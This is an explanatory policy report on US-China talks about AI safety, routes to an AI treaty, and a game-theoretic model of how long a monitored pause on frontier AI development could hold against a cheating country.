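China's official summary of the meeting, published by Xinhua in Chinese, does not mention military decisions. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. It also says Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*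 (2026), so a clearer text may follow.

Presidents Biden and Xi reached an earlier, better documented understanding in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that statement. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of weapon, but so far it rests on one American official's description. It also has little to do with the danger that most worries treaty supporters, because a company could lose control of a civilian model even if both armies kept their promise.

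### What each government wants

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), and in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI.

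Bessent also gives a security reason for the policy. He says some Chinese models are dangerous and already used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The administration evidently thinks it can talk to China about accidents while trying to slow it down.

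At least in public, China's government asks for more international rules than the American government does. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. He presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and to keep AI from being limited to a few countries and companies. It would be more like the bodies that share benefits than an inspectorate. A year later, at its annual conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times.

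China gives up little by making these proposals. They win it friends among countries that fear being left out, and an American refusal makes the United States look like the obstacle. Wang did not name any limit that China would accept. But China has accepted intrusive inspections under rules that applied equally to others, including hundreds under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nobody has made China a serious offer, so it would be wrong to assume it would refuse one.

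Many Chinese commentators distrust American motives. Asia Times reported in July that they attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear of losing the race, and expected more chip controls whatever happened. The November controls will have strengthened that view.

### Whether a freeze would keep China in second place

The United States and China are much closer in model quality than in chip supply. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

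A training run that took Colossus 2 a month would take the Chinese site about 14 months. At the rate of improvement the MIRI draft assumes, better algorithms would take nearly two and a half years to make up that gap. Chinese models are not that far behind, so Chinese companies must be making up the difference in other ways, such as using several sites, renting chips abroad or learning from American models. Two data centres are also a poor guide to each country's total computing power.

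The effect of a freeze on China would depend on what was frozen. If each country had to stop adding chips, the United States would keep its lead for as long as the agreement lasted, and China would give up its best chance of closing the gap. Soviet leaders refused the Baruch Plan partly because they thought it would put them at a similar permanent disadvantage. A ceiling on the size of any one training run would treat the two countries more equally. China could reach a ceiling like MIRI's with a small fraction of its chips, and America's extra chips would be useful only for running models and for smaller experiments.

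In the earlier game, suppose mutual restraint is worth only 2 points to China instead of 3, because China would be stuck in second place. Cheating still yields 4 − 3p on average, where p is the chance of being caught in time, so China would keep the agreement only if p were more than two thirds instead of one third. If second place were worth no more than the 1 point China would get from an open race, no inspection system could make the agreement attractive.

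The same calculation applies to the United States under an equal ceiling, because it would give up the value of its lead. Each government would therefore prefer the kind of limit the other likes least. They could bargain, for example by trading looser American chip controls for inspections. That would give China something it wants and make its computing power easier to monitor. But Bessent told CNBC that China has ordered few of the H200 chips it may already buy, because it is trying to build its own. He thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind. If he is right, American chips should still be valuable to China, but Beijing may not want to depend on a supplier that keeps changing the rules.

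### Two-thirds of the Senate

Even a US president who wanted a treaty might not be able to join it. Under the Constitution, two-thirds of the senators voting must consent, which is 67 if all 100 take part. No party has held that many seats since the 1960s. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, but they would still need many Republican votes.

A clear majority in the Senate is often not enough to approve a treaty. In 2012 a UN treaty on the rights of disabled people failed despite a vote of 61 to 38 in favor. The treaty banning all nuclear tests failed 48 to 51 in 1999. China had also signed that treaty and has never ratified it, so a defeat in the Senate can leave the other side unbound too. New START passed with 71 votes in 2010, but it continued a kind of arms control that senators had known for decades.

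In China, the legislature's standing committee ratifies treaties, and the Communist Party controls the committee, so Xi's decision would settle the matter. That makes consent quicker than in the United States, but American senators might doubt a promise that one man could reverse.

Presidents have several ways to avoid the two-thirds vote.

| Route | American approval needed | Binding under international law | Main weakness |
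|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of the Senate | Yes | 34 senators can block it |
| Agreement approved by Congress | President and majorities in both houses, usually with 60 senators to end debate | Yes | Still needs votes from both parties |
| Executive agreement | President alone | Yes | Gives the president no new powers over companies; a successor can end it |
| Political understanding | President alone | No | Either government can drop it without breaking the law |
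| Matching national laws | Congress, and China's own authorities | No | Either country can repeal its law |

Congress approved SALT I's limits on missiles by ordinary majorities in 1972, which is probably the best precedent for limiting AI without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An executive agreement made without Congress would be quicker. The 1963 hotline agreement, for example, took effect as soon as the American and Soviet representatives signed it. But a 1961 law bars presidents from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress, and lawyers would certainly argue over whether a cap on AI training runs limits armaments.

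A president can also leave a treaty without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and Trump did with the INF Treaty in 2019. Since any of these agreements could end with a change of president, the Senate's two-thirds vote is valuable mainly as a sign that both parties support the limits and that the next president might keep them. China may find that sign worth waiting for because it saw the United States leave the Iran deal.

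### Britain, the G20 and the UN

Other governments have been more willing to call for limits. During the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Guterres, in his last address to world leaders as secretary-general, asked for "responsible pacing". According to Aguirre (2026) in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the speeches but wanted countries to act at once through their own laws, by licensing AI companies and barring unsafe ones from their markets.

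Britain has the most specific diplomatic plan. It takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
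- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails on reporting and independent checks could become legal duties fairly easily, because an outsider can see whether a developer has reported an incident or let in an independent expert. The other two guardrails are goals, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI does what people want. Burnham has promised details of new international standards from Britain's AI Security Institute before the Miami summit, and these may matter more than the compact.

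The plan does not specify that the compact would be binding. The G20 cannot make law, and it works by consensus, so the United States or China could weaken any sentence. In September 2026, its innovation ministers issued a statement on national sovereignty, the principle a government would cite to keep foreign inspectors out. Burnham may have to choose between a vague text that everyone signs and a stricter one that the two most important countries reject.

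Countries have concluded strict treaties without the great powers before. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines has more than 160 parties and did a great deal to end the trade in mines, though the United States, China and Russia never joined. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which has been in force since 2021. Frontier AI is more like the second case, since the countries that build it would be the ones outside the treaty.

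Smaller countries do have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. A coalition that included these suppliers and the European market could make membership worthwhile for companies, if not for governments. But the Netherlands and Taiwan depend on the United States for their security and would be reluctant to use that leverage against it.

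### Public opinion

In a 2025 Gallup survey, about four in five Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In the same research, about four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A politician could use these results to support an agreement that slowed both the United States and China, or to oppose one that allowed China to catch up.

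In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was richer and more urban than the country as a whole, and Xi does not have to win elections. But the Chinese public seems unlikely to be pressing its government for limits on AI.

All these surveys came before the incidents of 2026, and opinion may well have hardened since. The campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s is a useful guide to what public pressure might achieve. Polls usually found that more than 70% of Americans supported a mutual freeze, and hundreds of thousands of people marched for one in New York in June 1982. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in its favour the next year, but the Senate rejected it, President Reagan opposed it throughout, and the freeze never happened. Still, many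 historians think the pressure made Reagan keener to negotiate, and the INF Treaty followed in 1987, once the Soviet Union had a leader who also wanted a treaty.

### A first stage or a substitute

Supporters of the talks can point out that arms control often began with steps this small. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the summit's emphasis on contacts between officials as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' friendship, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

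The 1963 hotline is an encouraging precedent because the test ban followed within two months, but that treaty also came after years of joint technical work, and nothing comparable is happening for AI. Washington and Beijing have not announced a joint study of verification or a negotiation about limits. Officials hold the AI dialogue alongside talks on tariffs and farm exports, so a trade quarrel could easily interrupt it. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip controls and the change of power in Congress to strain relations further.

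For now, the steps look more like a substitute for binding limits than a move toward them. The American government presents the dialogue as a way to manage competition and says openly that it intends to stay ahead. Like the White House accord with companies, the dialogue lets the government show concern about AI without accepting a rule. China can praise global rules knowing that Washington will not agree to them.

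That could change without either leader giving up much. After Chernobyl, governments needed only five months to adopt a duty to report nuclear accidents. Trump and Xi could turn their incident channel into a similar duty, with a list of events that each side must report and a deadline for reporting them. Trump could probably sign it as an executive agreement, and no inspector would have to enter a data centre. The duty would not limit either country's AI, but it would be the first legal obligation on AI between them.

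## Whether there is enough time

The United States and China could probably agree on a duty to report AI incidents within months, because it would require little of either. A limit on frontier AI needs much more preparation. Whether there is enough time for that depends on what has to be working and by when.

Besides a signed text, a working agreement needs ratification, inspectors and a planned response to violations. Nobody can fully test that response before someone cheats, though governments could rehearse parts of it, such as cutting power to a data centre within hours.

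The deadline is harder to choose. A ban on superintelligence has to take effect before anyone builds it, but there is an earlier danger point, when AI does nearly all AI research and capabilities might improve faster than officials could react. A reasonable minimum for "in time" is therefore to have limits in force and inspectors at work before AI research is fully automated. Someone who doubts that automated research would lead quickly to superintelligence can accept a later deadline.

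### How fast AI is moving

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), published in November 2026, reports how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) analyses the figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on OpenAI code that the company had kept out of training. The prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

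This measure leaves out the later stages of training, so it does not show that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on it, although almost three years separate them, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from those later stages (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the sample of text is small.

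There is also a more ordinary explanation. In a forum comment (*gw's Shortform*), gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the jump was catching up, and it may not continue.

METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence on overall pace. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The team saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration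 over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

What happens next depends on whether the acceleration of AI research compounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because that depends on how much AI researchers could improve AI with a fixed supply of chips.

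Forecasts range from about a year to about two decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Full automation of AI research | Median of late 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
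| METR's simple model | AI does over 99% of AI research | 2032 |
| Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 |

Legg's provisional estimate comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), and Hassabis's from Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argued for slower progress because AI still lacked many abilities that human work needs. Erdil also argued that automating researchers would not cause explosive progress, because research depends on experiments and computing power too.

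The argument about bottlenecks is still serious, but the forecast dates from April 2025, and the record since then favours people who expected faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's two to three years also took one to three times as long as expected, the range would be late 2028 to 2035. This is only a rough guide, because errors in six-month forecasts may not carry over to three-year ones.

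### How fast governments move

Treaties outside the nuclear field have taken anything from nine months to more than a decade to negotiate.

| Subject | Talks began | Signed | In force | Permanent inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals (Montreal Protocol) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | No |
| Anti-personnel mines | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 | No |
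| Chemical weapons | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | November 2013 | No text yet | – | Undecided |

The nine months of talks on the Montreal Protocol followed a long preparation. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments spent years on a general convention, which they adopted in 1985 without any limits. By the time they negotiated limits, they had agreed on a forum and on much of the science, and the largest manufacturer, DuPont, had come to support international controls.

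The mine ban was quick because its supporters negotiated it without the objectors. In 1996, talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, failed to produce a complete ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate one separately, and they finished in 14 months.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the same consensus rule since 2013. In November 2026 the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. After 13 years of discussion, the 128 parties agreed only to start drafting. They told a group of experts to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.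 The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that they chose "elaborate" because some governments objected to "negotiate".

The two fast treaties each covered a clearly defined product, and neither needed every country's consent. The Montreal Protocol could take effect with 11 ratifications if those countries accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Parties to both treaties report on themselves, so negotiators did not have to agree on who could inspect whose facilities.

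An AI treaty would share one of these advantages, because a few companies in two countries do most of the frontier work. But it would probably need inspectors, which makes the Chemical Weapons Convention the closer precedent. For seven years, the main obstacle to that convention was the Soviet Union's refusal to accept mandatory inspections on demand. The Soviet Union accepted them in August 1987, but governments needed five more years to finish the text and another four to bring it into force.

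No serious talks on AI are planned for January 2027. If they began then and moved at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, governments would sign a treaty in about October 2027 and it would take effect in early 2029, shortly after Kokotajlo's median date for automated AI research. At the pace of the chemical weapons talks after 1987, they would sign in mid-2032 and the treaty would take effect in late 2036, years too late on every forecast in the table except Erdil's.

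### How long a pause could last

An agreement reached in time might still fail before anyone had used the extra time it provided. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this risk mathematically. The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research, and each worries that the other will secretly resume work on capabilities.

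Gan first asks how long a cheating follower would need to catch a leader that stayed paused. The follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research advances at speed *a*, and it picks up the leader's ideas, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is *G* at the start and *a* stays constant, the catch-up time in months is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

Borrowing slows as the gap closes because there is less left to borrow, so the follower takes longer to catch up than its six-month lag suggests. In Gan's main example, which also lets the follower's own research speed up, borrowing supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, and catching up takes 12 months.

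The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan sets the restart time to zero in the main example, so the window begins at 12 months.

Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to make it unattractive. Each country gets 2.5 points from a mutual pause, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 1.0 from an open race. A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in the race. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, so the pause is better when *q* exceeds 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. This is close to the one-third threshold in the simpler game used earlier.

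Gan then calculates how much monitoring is needed to reach this chance. If inspectors would detect a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings a month, their chance of detecting it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. For a 12-month window, that is 0.0319 findings a month, or an average wait of about 31 months.

Finally, each country must prefer a monitored pause to a race. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 points more than a race, and Gan assumes that monitoring subtracts 27 × *m* points from each country's payoff, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Even at that rate, monitoring can deter a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9, months.

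The window starts well above this minimum but shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips and double their compute every six months, while the gap between their best models stays the same. A country that cheats later therefore has more chips to close that gap.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country, in points |
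|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 |

The cost of enough monitoring passes 1.5 points at month 18.9, after which both countries would rather race than pay it. A fixed standard for how quickly inspectors must detect a breakout can fail even sooner. Detecting one within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

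### Which assumptions matter most

How far these dates move when one assumption changes is more useful than the dates themselves, which are not predictions. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
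| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60% of the control in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, and borrows nothing | Never begins |
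| AI would take 36 months, not 18, to go from automating coding to beating all human scientists | 19.1 |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. The model stops applying at month 31.8. Gan's pause is due to end at month 36, so a country that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

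The cost of monitoring matters a great deal, but nobody knows what it would be. This strengthens the case for funding verification now, whether or not one supports a treaty. How alike the United States and China are matters just as much. China's shortage of advanced chips would help to keep the window open. Looser American chip controls in exchange for inspections might persuade China to sign, but in Gan's model they would also shorten the time the agreement could last. Stopping the growth of compute would prevent the window from shrinking in this way, but China would object to being kept in second place.

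Gan's results could be too pessimistic because the model counts a follower's breakout as a success once the follower overtakes the paused leader. In the main example, a leader that restarted only on schedule would still be the first to reach AI that beats human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If all that matters is reaching that level first, the follower gains much less by cheating.

However, the monitoring in the main example is only just enough to deter cheating. If a government cheated anyway, it would succeed about 68% of the time. Someone who thinks a single breakout could be fatal will want better odds. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would require about 0.19 findings a month (ln(10)/12), even at the start of the pause. Each country would then lose 5.2 points, more than three times what either would accept.

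The model also leaves out false alarms and the military secrets that inspectors might learn, both of which would make agreement harder. Gan's basic point holds despite these doubts. In every variation that gave the countries any window at the start, that window had shrunk by month 24. The five-year pause in Plan A is about three times as long as the main example allows.

### What could be ready sooner

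The United States and China could bring an agreement on AI into force as soon as both had approved it, without waiting for dozens of ratifications. The chemical weapons talks are a partial precedent. In 1989 Washington and Moscow agreed to exchange data on their stockpiles and visit each other's sites, more than three years before the global treaty was ready to sign. But their 1990 agreement to destroy most of the weapons never entered into force. A two-country deal on AI would also leave out every other developer, so it would become less useful as they caught up.

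States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it formally takes effect. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed much of world trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Syria also applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally in 2013. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people on 21 August, the United States threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed in September to join the convention. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, 41 days after the attack.

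That speed required a finished treaty and a trained inspectorate, which had together taken 17 years to create. The disarmament was also incomplete. Syria gave up its declared chemical stockpile within a year but kept some capability, and UN investigators held its government responsible for another sarin attack in 2017. An American president could probably apply an AI treaty provisionally only as far as existing law allowed, so a cap on private training runs might still have to wait for Congress.

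The MIRI researchers drafted their agreement partly so that a text would be ready in a crisis. But better algorithms would soon make any compute limit in such a draft too loose. It would be better to settle the duties, the inspection rights and the method for setting limits in advance, and fill in the numbers when the text is needed. Governments could also train inspectors before the treaty took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention's signatories set up a preparatory commission in 1993, and inspections began within about two months of the treaty's entry into force in 1997.

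Gan's model also suggests that if a pause is short enough to end before a cheating follower could catch up, the leader cannot be overtaken, however badly the inspectors perform. In the main example, the countries could begin with a pause of just under 12 months and little monitoring. They would have to shorten it at each renewal, to about eight and a half months the second time, because compute would have grown. This would protect the leader better than the follower, which would still have to worry that the leader was cheating. A cheating follower could also narrow the gap, though not close it. But a short pause might be possible years before the inspection system needed for a long one is ready.

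Companies or national governments could start a slowdown without a treaty, while governments are still talking. Pachocki proposes that companies set common limits on how well their models predict text, and cross each limit only when they have become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan objects that measuring text prediction leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Companies could game such a limit, or respond to it by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

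The time gained might also be too short. Lifland estimates that the wait in Amodei's proposed law would gain only about two months, whereas even the Montreal Protocol took nine months to negotiate. Gan warns that a rule making researchers use an older model, which is similar to Amodei's wait, raises the global chance of catastrophe in the main scenario from 80% to 87% if only one country adopts it and the other keeps racing. The delay comes late, when AI is already dangerous, and lets a less careful rival catch up.

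A complete pause by the leader does much better in the same scenario. If it stops for the full 12 months but continues its safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a mutual pause of the same length. The leader would use up its whole lead, however, so it would be relying on talks to succeed within the year. These figures assume that the danger ends once either country completes its AI programme. If the follower's programme stays dangerous after that, a pause by the leader alone reduces the chance only from 99% to 94%.

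### Whether haste makes bad rules

People who would rather wait can reply that a treaty written in nine months will contain mistakes, and that treaties are hard to change. The Montreal Protocol did contain some. It required wealthy countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which scientists soon considered far too little. Industry also replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to cut those only in 2016.

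They corrected the first mistake much faster, because the negotiators had planned for it. Two-thirds of the parties can vote to tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers, and the change binds all of them without further ratification. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved wealthy countries' deadline up to 1996. The protocol did not yet cover hydrofluorocarbons, so limiting them required a formal amendment.

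Careful negotiation doesn't prevent such gaps either. The Chemical Weapons Convention took almost 13 years to negotiate. It banned the use of any poison as a weapon, but its lists of chemicals for routine declaration and inspection left out the Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union had developed in secret. Governments added them in 2019, after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

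An AI treaty could copy the ozone treaty's method of changing limits by vote, although voting helps little when there are only two parties and each can refuse a change. Negotiators might instead have the agreement expire after two or three years unless both sides renew it. This would keep a bad rule from lasting, but each government would also know exactly when to have its chips ready for a race.
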